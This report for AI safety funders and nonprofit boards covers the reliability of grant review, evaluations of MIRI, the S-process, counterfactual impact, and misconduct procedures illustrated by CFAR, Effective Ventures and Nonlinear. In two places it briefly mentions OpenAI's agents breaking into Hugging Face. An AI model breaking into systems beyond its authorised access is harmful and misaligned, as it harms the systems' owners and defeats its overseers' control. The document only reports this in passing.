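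This is less damning than it sounds, because the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18% of submissions. Reviewers find it much harder to tell very good applications from good ones than good ones from bad ones. Across the full range of NIH submissions, reliability is above 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that scores are unrelated to the application and 1 means perfect agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern, with pairs of reviewers agreeing 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones.

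For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging more reviews raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.23, the figure for Norway's national research council, four reviewers reach 0.54. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the four funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. Few AI safety funders could find 14 qualified people with no tie to the applicant.

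Choosing better reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. Reviewers picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to dispute. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed roughly 6% less. Reviewers who were consistently outliers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so removing them would change little.

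Discussion makes grant reviewers agree more, but not necessarily judge more accurately. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that agreement rose from 0.08 among individual reviewers to 0.67 within panels after they discussed the applications. But agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Even so, scores predict results a little. Among the 137,215 standard research grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points out of 100) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%, after allowing for the applicant's track record, experience and institution. These are averages, though. Among applications with scores in the top fifth, the score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in productivity, so it is little help in choosing between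 two good proposals. No AI safety funder has made enough grants to test its own reviewers this way.

Reviewers are therefore more useful for rejecting weak proposals than for ranking strong ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that Pier's team suggested a modified lottery, in which reviewers reject the weaker proposals and a random draw selects from the rest. That could suit an agency with thousands of similar applications. An AI safety funder with forty very different ones would probably do better to let an informed grantmaker choose, provided the grantmaker writes down why and somebody checks later.

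### How outsiders assessed MIRI

MIRI has received more published scrutiny than almost any other AI safety nonprofit. In 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend it. He relied on the institute's public writing and on long conversations with its supporters.

One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an "agent", a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. He expected AI to work more like Google Maps, a "tool" that suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's theory of "Friendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

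Karnofsky's other objections were to the organization. It published little for its size and had set few clear goals to be measured against. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget. He concluded that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and accepted many of the complaints, particularly about past management. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described fixes such as consolidating the bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. He also wrote that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most of them told him nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice. The co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization.

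The criticisms of management have proved the most accurate. The theft was on record, and the staff agreed with the other criticisms. The forecast about tools has proved less accurate, since AI companies now sell agents that act on their own, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reading the public record was a good way to learn that the institute was badly run, but a much less reliable way to predict how the technology would develop.

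In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky was by then executive director, tried a more technical method. MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. All five came from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" programme, a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should handle problems such as judging statements it cannot yet prove. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and two of the four reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. A programme officer spent about 100 hours on the research agenda, and the advisers and decision-makers then met for a day.

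Reviewers thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper that a reviewer found technically impressive and another that divided opinion. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

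Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than $1.5 million a year. It wanted to allow for its own uncertainty, bring more researchers into the field, reward MIRI for describing the problem of giving AI the right goals when few others had, and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and hoped to double its research team again. Open Philanthropy had learned a good deal about the papers from twelve reviewers but much less about how much to give, and it admitted that it could have made a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year.

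MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the ideas with its staff. MIRI may have been right, but then a funder could not use the reviews to tell good work from bad and would need another test. Open Philanthropy did not find a compelling one.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that two of the reviewed papers were not very compelling alone. Each gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. One kept the probabilities consistent with the logical links between claims, and the other with observed patterns. The simplest versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to a more general method called logical induction. Reviewers who read one paper at a time could hardly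 have predicted this. MIRI had also submitted logical induction as its fifth result, but asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. It did so partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. If reviews in this field are no more reliable than those in Norway, a single review is a weak basis for such an increase.

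From 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private, so that work could not be reviewed in this way. In early 2020 Open Philanthropy still recommended giving it another $7.7 million over two years. That December MIRI said the line of research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. Its 2025 accounts reflect that decision, with more money going to outreach and less to research.

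The failure shows why a loose test is a problem, though it does not strictly vindicate the 2016 reviewers, who had judged MIRI's older programme. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that after two years it would probably need to see a stronger case for the old research, impressive results from newer work, "and/or new positive impact along some other dimension". Almost any active organization could meet the last condition.

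### Critics with no money to give

MIRI had a good reason to cooperate with a possible donor, but other critics have to rely on public records and whatever insiders tell them. In 2023, anonymous contributors using the name "Omega" published critical profiles of two organizations on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said their group included two technical safety researchers and that signing their names would be professionally unwise.

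In one profile, the critics faulted Redwood Research for having too few senior machine learning researchers, producing too little for its funding and having problems with its work culture. The other profile covered Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Omega thought Conjecture's research was weak and its plan for balancing profit and safety unclear. Both organizations saw drafts. Redwood sent corrections before publication, and Omega included Conjecture's response in the profile.

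Anonymous critics may be rivals or people with a grudge, so readers should give more weight to claims they can check. Anyone can compare a group's budget with its list of publications, but an anonymous account of its work culture needs support from someone willing to be named, or at least from documents. Any group that funders rely on deserves this scrutiny, and a funder could commission it from a critic who will not apply for its grants.

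Criticism of research also goes out of date. Redwood later concentrated on AI control, and OpenAI chose it to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's choice is better evidence of Redwood's standing than the grant from Coefficient Giving, because Coefficient was already Redwood's main funder when Omega wrote its criticisms in 2023. Neither the choice nor the grant shows that those criticisms were wrong at the time.

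### The S-process

A funder whose reviewers disagree could simply average their scores, but that favours proposals that everyone finds acceptable over ones that a single reviewer finds outstanding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method designed to do the opposite, the "S-process" (short for "simulation process"). According to the fund's own description, quoted in *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, it works roughly like this:

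1. Advisers called recommenders study the applications. For each one, they state how much good each further dollar would do. The first dollar is normally worth the most, and the value falls to zero once the applicant has all it can use.
2. The recommenders discuss their figures and adjust them.
3. Each funder states how much it wants to defer to each recommender.
4. An algorithm gives out the money in small slices. Each recommender in turn gives a slice to whichever applicant they value most, given what that applicant has already received.
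5. The funders look at the result and make final changes.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 to give out, $100,000 at a time, and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Ana and Ben are judging a research lab, a training course and a watchdog group. The table shows how many points of value each of them assigns to each applicant's first, second, third and fourth $100,000.

| | Lab | Course | Watchdog |
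| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10, 8, 5, 2 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | 9, 8, 5, 2 |

The algorithm then runs as follows.

| Turn | Recommender | Best two options | Money goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana | Lab 10, Course 7 | Lab |
| 2 | Ben | Watchdog 9, Course 7 | Watchdog |
| 3 | Ana | Lab 8, Course 7 | Lab |
| 4 | Ben | Watchdog 8, Course 7 | Watchdog |
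| 5 | Ana | Course 7, Lab 5 | Course |
| 6 | Ben | Course 6, Watchdog 5 | Course |

Each applicant ends up with $200,000. On the last turn, Ben values the course at 6 instead of 7 because Ana has just given it the first $100,000.

If the funder had only $400,000, the course would have received nothing, even though both recommenders like it. Averaging their scores would have ranked the course first, with 7 points for its first $100,000, against 5 for the lab and 4.5 for the watchdog. How much the funder trusts each recommender matters just as much. If the funder had deferred to Ana alone, the lab and the course would have split the $600,000 equally, and the watchdog would have received nothing.

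Since reviewers agree so little about which proposals are best, there is a good case for funding one that a single well-informed person strongly favours. Averaging reviewers' scores would tend to reject unusual research, where a small field might find something new. The method also makes recommenders say how much money an applicant can use well, which a score out of ten doesn't show.

But one enthusiast can also be wrong, or be a friend of the applicant. In the example, Ben's zero for the lab does not stop Ana from funding it, even if he gave the zero because he thinks the lab's work is dangerous. He can object only in the discussion or by persuading the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* lists some grants as controversially recommended, so outsiders can at least see that recommenders disagreed. Funders may also make grants that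 the process did not endorse, so a grant from one of them may not have had any recommender's support.

### What would have happened without the grant

The group that wants to study monitoring would use its $1 million to employ five researchers for a year. That looks like $200,000 per researcher-year. But suppose there is a 40% chance that another funder would have paid instead. Suppose also that, if nobody paid, the researchers would have found other safety work worth half as much. The grant then adds:

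5 researcher-years × 60% × 50% = 1.5 researcher-years

The real price is about $667,000 per researcher-year. But the 40% is a guess, and so is how the other funder would use the $1 million it would save by not paying for this project. The table shows how many researcher-years the grant adds under different guesses. In the last column, the other funder spends the $1 million on something that adds 1.5 researcher-years.

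| Chance that another funder would have paid | Other funder's savings do no good | Other funder's savings add 1.5 researcher-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.60 |

When the chance that another funder would have paid rises from 10% to 90%, the grant's estimated value falls by a factor of nine if that funder's savings do no good, but only by a third if the savings go to other useful work. At 90%, an assessor can therefore get an answer of 0.25 or 1.6 depending on how they assume the other funder would use the savings. In AI safety the last column is often closer to the truth, because the other funder is usually Coefficient Giving or another specialist that would spend the money within the field.

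The grant's value also depends on what the researchers would have done without it. If they would have done equally valuable work on a company's safety team, the grant adds nothing in the first calculation. If they would instead have made AI more dangerous, doing half as much harm as the good they do at the nonprofit, the grant adds 4.5 researcher-years instead of 1.5. Open Philanthropy made a judgement of this kind in 2016, when it guessed that MIRI was generally not drawing researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as top AI companies.

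Assessors cannot measure these things exactly, but they can estimate them by asking other funders what they would have paid, asking the applicant what it did the last time a funder turned it down, and finding out what became of similar groups that got no money. They should report a range and say which assumption affects the estimate most.

Training programmes offer a better chance to measure counterfactual impact, because they reject some people who are almost as good as those they accept. Suppose a programme spends $5 million on 100 fellows, and 80 of them are working in AI safety two years later. That suggests a cost of $62,500 per new safety worker. But if 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place are also working in the field, the programme has added only about 20 people, at $250,000 each. The fellows may have been slightly stronger to begin with, and the comparison leaves out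 any improvement in the work of people who would have joined the field anyway. Still, a programme that wants funders to trust its results should track its rejected applicants as well as its alumni, because a survey of alumni alone can't show how many would have entered the field without it.

### Checking the forecast

A useful forecast for the monitoring grant might be "70% likely that a frontier AI company will be using the group's software by the end of 2028". The assessor can score it by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an assessor who averages above 0.25 over 30 grants has done worse than that and should be less confident or let someone else choose.

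A good score does not prove that the grants reduced risk, because a company might adopt software that doesn't work. The assessor should therefore also forecast quality, such as whether an independent team will find that the monitor catches most hidden misbehaviour in a new test. The forecasts should be on file before the money is paid out. Someone else should decide whether they came true, since the assessor may be biased towards counting them as correct.

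## Handling allegations of misconduct

Leaders accused of misconduct should not control the inquiry. This rule is hard to follow in a ten-person group, which may have no human resources staff. The founder may manage everyone, and the outsiders who know the field well may be the founder's friends. A board needs a written procedure before anyone complains, because people will suspect that one written afterwards favours one side.

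### Three kinds of misconduct

Research misconduct, financial misconduct and mistreatment of staff need different investigators.

| | Research misconduct | Financial misconduct | Harassment or mistreatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical allegation | Someone invented results or copied another person's work | Someone stole money or hid payments to insiders | A manager harassed, bullied or retaliated against an employee |
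| Investigator | Two researchers in the field who have never worked with the accused | A forensic accountant | A trained workplace investigator, often an employment lawyer |
| Secure first | Raw data, code and model transcripts | Bank access and accounting records | The complainant's safety, then emails and messages |

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest mistakes and differences of opinion. An evaluator who misreads a benchmark score should publish a correction, but one who deletes runs that contradict a finding should face an inquiry. If an AI company controls the evaluation transcripts, the evaluator's access agreement should let an investigator read them in confidence.

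Financial misconduct most often comes to light because somebody reports it. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about frauds they had investigated. Tips had uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audits 14%, management reviews 13% and external audits 3%. Employees supplied just over half of the tips. The survey cannot include undetected frauds, and audits may also prevent some thefts. But if a small nonprofit pays for an audit while its bookkeeper can report concerns only to the founder, it has neglected a more likely way to discover theft.

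Some complaints need two investigators. If a founder pays a partner out of grant money and threatens the bookkeeper who objects, an accountant can trace the payments, but someone else should interview the bookkeeper.

### The procedure, step by step

1. **Intake.** Staff complain to someone outside the line of management, such as an employment lawyer on contract, with an independent director as a second choice. That person replies within two days and explains the limits of confidentiality before hearing the details.
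2. **Triage.** Within five days, the contact and an independent director decide what kind of complaint it is, how urgent it is, and whether the alleged conduct would break the law or the nonprofit's rules. They do not decide whether it is true.
3. **Protection.** On the same day, the independent directors remove the accused's power over the complainant's work, pay and references. They forbid retaliation in writing and preserve the records. If two people have to be separated, the accused should normally be the one to move.
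4. **Investigator.** Within ten days, the independent directors hire someone who has never worked for, lived with or dated any of the leaders. The nonprofit's usual lawyer is a poor choice, because the founder probably sends that lawyer work.
5. **Scope.** Before the first interview, the directors write down the questions, the period covered and who will receive the report. They should ask the investigator to look for similar incidents and to find out what managers did about earlier warnings.
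6. **Standard of proof.** The investigator decides whether each allegation is more likely true than not, the usual standard in civil courts. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would leave many real victims working for the person who harmed them. A lower standard would let a rumour end a career.
7. **Hearing both sides.** The accused receives the allegations in enough detail to answer them, sees the substance of the evidence and has ten days to reply. The complainant can then respond to that reply. The investigator should finish within about two months of the complaint.
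8. **Decision.** Within a week of the report, the independent directors decide which findings to accept and then, separately, what to do about them. They give both people written reasons.
9. **Appeal.** Either person can appeal within ten days because of an unfair procedure, new evidence or a disproportionate penalty. Someone who took no part in the decision hears the appeal within another ten days.
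10. **Publication.** The directors publish the outcome only after the appeal, since a correction would reach fewer people than the original announcement.

The procedure stalls if the complainant does not want the accused to know about the complaint, because nobody can fairly punish a person who has had no chance to respond. The contact can still record the complaint, ask whether the complainant would act if someone else came forward, and watch for a pattern. If other people are in serious danger, the contact may have to act anyway, so the contact discusses confidentiality with the complainant first.

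### Why close communities are hard cases

The US National Academies' 2018 report *Sexual Harassment of Women*, which covers academic science, engineering and medicine, found that an organization's climate was the strongest predictor of whether harassment occurred. People are at greater risk where they think complaints are dangerous or pointless and offenders go unpunished. Formal reporting was the least common response to harassment. The report also found that victims tend to stay silent when they depend on mentors or when informal networks spread rumours and accusations.

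Both complainants and the accused are especially vulnerable in AI safety. A specialist in AI control may have only a handful of possible employers, whose leaders know one another and share a main funder. The grantmaker who decides whether to fund a complainant's next project may be a former colleague of the accused. A false rumour about the accused can reach every possible employer within days.

Some people also live with their colleagues or managers, so an employee who complains about a housemate may lose a job, a home and a group of friends at once. Asking a mutual friend to investigate feels kinder than hiring a lawyer, but the friend then has to choose between two people they will keep seeing socially.

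*Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), a TIME article, reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the movement. Their accounts do not establish how common such behaviour is, in AI safety or elsewhere, but they led to an inquiry into a charity trustee whose conduct one of the women had reported two years earlier.

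### A disputes panel without the right tools

An earlier inquiry failed at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit whose reasoning workshops many AI safety researchers have attended. In January 2018, a CFAR volunteer's former partner brought allegations of abuse against him to CFAR's disputes panel. The panel, made up of one CFAR employee and two outside volunteers, recommended in April against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed.

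The panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect people's privacy, so the leaders made their decision without knowing that anyone had alleged abuse. In September three public posts described the allegations, and other people came forward with their own accounts. CFAR judged the allegations credible and disbanded the panel.

CFAR's later review of its mistakes is unusually frank, though its own staff wrote it and it includes no reply from the accused. According to the review, the panel's report repeated the man's descriptions of himself almost word for word. The panel had no policy on when to contact other former partners to look for a pattern, and CFAR had not made sure that the panel researched how to investigate abuse. Some staff were friends with the man. Others had kept him out of certain events because his behaviour worried them, but CFAR had no consistent policy on excluding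 people.

CFAR had a complaint channel outside management and a panel that included outsiders, but it lacked a trained investigator, adequate interim protection and a usable report. The accused man attended two of CFAR's after-parties while the complaint was pending or afterwards. An investigator could have protected the complainant by removing names and identifying details while still listing each allegation, the evidence for it and the finding. CFAR worried that its panel had done harm by appearing to clear him, since people might have trusted him more than if nobody had investigated.

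The review suggested that anyone who preferred to talk to an outsider contact Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Two years later, Wise had to deal with a complaint about a trustee of the charity that housed CEA.

### A trustee's conduct at Effective Ventures

The charity was Effective Ventures (EV), and the trustee was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who joined its British board in 2020. EV's finances and ties to FTX were under scrutiny when his conduct became public. In 2021 a woman told Wise about his behaviour several years earlier, when he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. Alter reported, without naming him, that the woman was surprised to find she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her there.

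Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologized. Wise said that the woman thanked her for her help. Wise told part of what she knew to two members of EV's boards, one as Cotton-Barratt's colleague and the other as her manager. The full boards learned that the story was about him only after TIME published it on 3 February 2023.

He resigned on 11 February. The remaining British trustees, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, announced that a law firm would investigate both his behaviour and how Wise's team had responded. They said that his account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he acknowledged making significant mistakes and also regretted his behaviour in other cases.

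The boards of EV's British and American charities published their conclusions about a year later. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and that several were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. The boards also found that he had kept contacting at least one woman after she asked him to stop. He said this finding confused him, but called the overall picture broadly accurate and his actions "wrong and harmful".

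EV banned Cotton-Barratt from its activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training before returning. The boards found that Wise's team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt. The boards had no clear evidence that this biased her, but her team had no rule for handing over such a case or telling the board about it.

From February 2023 EV did much of what a good procedure requires. It hired an outside firm, recused the American director who managed Wise's team, showed Cotton-Barratt a draft and published reasons for a limited penalty. But the process took a year, and half the ban had passed by the time it ended. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the people interviewed could not respond to it directly. EV said it had withheld detail to keep them anonymous, and advised readers to draw weaker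 conclusions as a result.

A better process would have made the biggest difference in 2021. Wise would have handed the case to someone who was not a friend of the accused. Because the accused was a trustee, a rule would have automatically sent it to an independent trustee and an outside lawyer, who could have looked for a pattern two years before TIME did. When a commenter asked whether anyone would have investigated without the article, Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have seen the need to do more, but that she might not have.

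In a comment under EV's findings, Wise wrote that she should have asked for permission to consult a colleague, and should have contacted a woman whom Cotton-Barratt thought he had made uncomfortable. Her team has since changed how it works. In one difficult case, two caseworkers wrote down their questions and proposals separately before comparing them, which makes one person's friendship or first impression less likely to determine the outcome.

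### Nonlinear

Former employees of Nonlinear, a small organization that starts and supports AI safety projects, told their stories to an outsider who had no authority over the organization. Ben Pace managed a shared office whose visitors included AI safety researchers. When two of Nonlinear's founders applied to visit, he heard serious complaints about how they treated staff. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating, by his own estimate, and interviewed 10 to 15 people. In September 2023 he published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*.

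The post relied heavily on two former employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the founders, Kat Woods, her partner Emerson Spartz and his brother Drew. Alice and Chloe described low pay, isolation and fear of retaliation. In December Nonlinear published a long reply that denied most of the accusations and included about 200 pages of further evidence. An investigator could have checked some of the main points in dispute.

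| Allegation in Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply | Evidence to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice ran short of money while waiting for Nonlinear to pay her. | Nonlinear paid her on time, and she had been late in claiming expenses. | Bank statements and expense records |
| The founders refused requests to live separately. | Alice lived or worked apart from them for two of her four months. | Bookings and housemates |
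| Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border. | The request was for legal medicine from a pharmacy. | Messages and the relevant drug laws |
| The founders intimidated both women into silence. | Woods warned Alice that she would tell her own side, which would end Alice's career, unless Alice stopped spreading falsehoods. | Messages and witnesses |

Records could settle much of the first three disputes. The last also requires judgement, because Nonlinear's own paraphrase confirms that Woods mentioned the end of Alice's career. An investigator would have to decide whether this was a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods or a threat from a powerful person to a former employee. The answer depends partly on whether Alice's claims were true.

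Pace told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information and that they should allow for this. The warning is useful but hard to follow, because readers do not know how much bad news the same search would turn up at an ordinary organization. He also disclosed that he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money after publication, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. Witnesses deserve compensation for their time, but paying the main accusers after an accusation appears gives doubters a reason to distrust them. A neutral third party could have covered their costs at an agreed rate, whatever the investigation found.

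The biggest weakness was that Pace assembled the allegations and obtained permission to publish them before he put the full list to the founders in a three-hour call. Emerson Spartz called Pace's written account of their replies a good summary. But Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for defamation if Pace did not wait. Pace published on schedule, and within days Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims. Pace's colleagues deny that Nonlinear gave them credible signs of contrary evidence before publication, and they saw the threat to sue as intimidation.

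Pace protected his sources' names, looked for other witnesses and gave the founders some chance to answer. But he investigated the allegations, judged them and published the findings himself, and nobody could hear an appeal. Alice and Chloe had left by July 2022, so waiting another week in September 2023 would probably have done little harm. Accused people can use a delay to pressure witnesses, but an investigator can reduce that risk by collecting statements first.

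A better process would have needed someone with power over Nonlinear. According to Pace, Nonlinear received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2022. A funder could have made the grant conditional on an outside complaints contact and cooperation with any investigation. The employees could then have complained to someone other than a community office manager, and the founders could have given their records to someone who had not already written the article.

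Many people expected CEA's Community Health team to fill this gap. In the comments under *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, Pace's follow-up post, Chana Messinger, a manager on the team, wrote that the team did not see pursuing justice as its mission and rarely published findings. Sometimes it could not act because complainants had not let it ask for the other side. One commenter, citing the team's published summaries, counted 19 cases of interpersonal harm in about a year. A team like this can give advice and notice patterns, but an employer still needs its own procedure.

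### Complaints in 2026

In February 2026, a former CEA employee described in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) how the organization had handled sexual harassment against her. She wrote that a colleague had circulated a document that speculated about her mental health and discussed, in sexual terms, a rape she had suffered outside work. Two independent legal reviews and a settlement followed. She did not name the colleague, and she presented the post as her own experience and perspective.

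Fran later said at least 11 people had received the document. By her account, the investigator who heard her appeal found that managers had failed to recognize the harassment or take the reasonable steps to prevent it that British law requires. The investigator found no evidence that they had knowingly ignored it. CEA's chief executive apologized publicly and said Fran should never have had to carry the burden of getting the organization to act.

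Her case shows the value of an appeal. It also shows why anyone who receives a sensitive document about a colleague should immediately stop it from circulating, even if its author presents it as a workplace concern. One person can assess the concern without others reading about someone's trauma.

That October, she and two colleagues began collecting confidential reports of harassment and discrimination in AI safety and effective altruism. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) said they would use the reports to urge funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy to set minimum standards for grantees. The reports can show where procedures fail, but they can't measure how common harassment is, because people with bad experiences are the most likely to respond.

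Funders should set basic requirements for how grantees handle complaints, such as an outside contact, a rule for complaints about leaders and a yearly count of cases. They should not investigate grantees themselves, because staff might keep quiet if they thought a complaint would lead to everyone losing their jobs, and a funder that had praised the founder would have its own reputation to protect.

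### Public posts and confidential inquiries

Public accusations have worked where private complaints failed. CFAR reversed its decision after the September 2018 posts, and EV's full boards learned about their trustee because of a magazine article. Publicity also warns people whom no single employer can protect, such as applicants and event guests. Leaders who expect exposure may behave better, and one person's account can encourage others to come forward.

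But a public post can harm the people it accuses before anyone has tested the claims, and its author cannot control what follows. Nonlinear's founders said they had lost invitations because of rumours before Pace wrote anything. Publicity can also harm complainants. In its reply, Nonlinear made claims about its accusers' private lives, which a confidential inquiry could have kept from thousands of readers.

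Publicity may also discourage reporting. After EV's announcement, an anonymous commenter who said she was a woman wrote that she would now never take a concern to Community Health, because she thought the reaction to Cotton-Barratt was disproportionate. Other readers thought the team had done far too little. Some victims want a manager to stop someone's behaviour without making that person notorious, and they would not report it if the procedure always ended in public exposure.

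Anyone who publishes an allegation also risks a defamation claim. In the United States, a person suing over a statement on a matter of public concern generally has to prove that it was false, and public figures must also prove that the author knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, the person suing must show serious harm to their reputation, but an author who relies on truth as a defence has to prove it. Calling something an allegation does not remove the risk in either country. The best protection is to check each factual claim with the accused, keep the evidence and separate facts from opinions.

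Allegations should usually go first to a confidential inquiry with a fixed deadline and a published outcome. A complainant has good reason to go public if the accused controls the inquiry, if no inquiry exists, or if the deadline passes without an explanation. Before publishing allegations, the author should send the accused every serious claim and allow at least a week for a reply, unless someone is in immediate danger. If the reply includes records that contradict a claim, the author should check them before publishing, even if this means missing a planned date.

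When a nonprofit publishes the outcome of an investigation, it should state who investigated, which questions they answered, what they found and what the board did. It can leave out complainants' names and identifying details. If the allegation never became public and the investigator rejected it, a yearly count of cases is enough, since naming the accused would spread the rumour.

### Silence agreements

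A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing specified information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism, even if it is true. An AI safety nonprofit has good reasons to use non-disclosure agreements, since its staff may handle unreleased models, security flaws or a complainant's medical details. It has little good reason to use non-disparagement agreements, because former employees are among the few people who can tell funders that a founder mistreats staff or hides results.

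Pace wrote that Woods expected an understanding with employees that neither side would say bad things about the other. A founder gives up much less under such an understanding than an employee, who can no longer warn the next recruit. Formal agreements can be more coercive. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms for departing staff after Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

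The law limits some agreements that stop employees from discussing misconduct. In the United States, the Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents employers from enforcing nondisclosure and nondisparagement clauses about sexual harassment or assault if the employee signed them before the dispute arose. It does not cover settlements signed afterwards. California goes further and bars settlements of many harassment and discrimination claims from hiding the underlying facts, though they can keep the amount secret. Whistleblower laws add other exceptions.

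Settlements are the hardest case because an employer may pay more for silence, and some complainants want both the money and the privacy. A total ban on confidentiality terms could leave them worse off. But confidentiality would expose future colleagues of the accused to a risk they hadn't agreed to. The National Academies recommended that legislators prohibit confidentiality terms that let harassers move to another institution and conceal earlier findings. Complainants should be able to require that their identity stay private, but the nonprofit should not pay for silence about what a leader did.

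A nonprofit can adopt a short policy on agreements that restrict what people can say about it. Under the policy, final pay and standard severance would never depend on a promise not to criticize the nonprofit. Any confidentiality clause would list what it covers and leave people free to speak to regulators, the police, lawyers, doctors and the board. Each year the nonprofit would publish the number of these agreements it had signed. Funders should ask for that number before renewing a grant, and ask separately whether any of the agreements involved a current leader.

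### Ninety days with a founder on the board

In the earlier example, the five board members are the founder, the co-founder, a funder's programme officer, the founder's friend and a retired hospital administrator. A researcher complains that the founder repeatedly pressed her for a relationship and removed her from a paper after she refused. He denies both claims and says she missed deadlines.

A year earlier, while nobody was under suspicion, the board created a committee with the power to hire an investigator, suspend any executive and dismiss the chief executive after an inquiry. California requires at least two directors on any committee that exercises the board's powers, and only the administrator is fully independent, so the board appointed the administrator and the programme officer. The programme officer is an imperfect choice, but has less reason than the co-founder or the friend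 to protect the founder, and agrees to take no part in the foundation's grant decisions about the nonprofit until the case ends.

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The researcher calls the outside contact, who explains the procedure and the limits of confidentiality. |
| 2 | The contact informs the committee. An outside technician copies the relevant messages and the paper's editing history before the founder knows about the complaint. |
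| 5 | The committee tells the founder the general subject of the complaint, puts him on paid leave and forbids retaliation. The head of operations runs the nonprofit. |
| 10 | The committee hires an investigator and signs the scope. |
| 14 | The founder receives the allegations in writing. |
| 15–45 | The investigator interviews the researcher, the founder, witnesses suggested by each of them, and former staff whom neither suggested. |
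| 46–56 | Both people read a summary of the evidence and reply to it. |
| 63 | The investigator delivers the report. |
| 68 | The committee decides and gives both people written reasons. |
| 78 | The time for an appeal ends. |
| 87 | An outside lawyer, named in the policy, decides any appeal. |
| 90 | The committee tells staff and funders the outcome and publishes a short statement. |

The committee should tell staff on day 5 that the founder is on leave and that the leave is not a finding against him. If he resigns on day 30, the investigator should finish anyway, as Effective Ventures' investigator did after Cotton-Barratt left. Otherwise he could start another organization a month later with no finding on record. If he refuses an interview, the investigator should rely on the other evidence and not treat his refusal as an admission.

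Dismissing the founder from his job would not necessarily remove him from the board, and his friend's vote could keep him there. The bylaws can prevent this by ending an employee's board seat when the employment ends.

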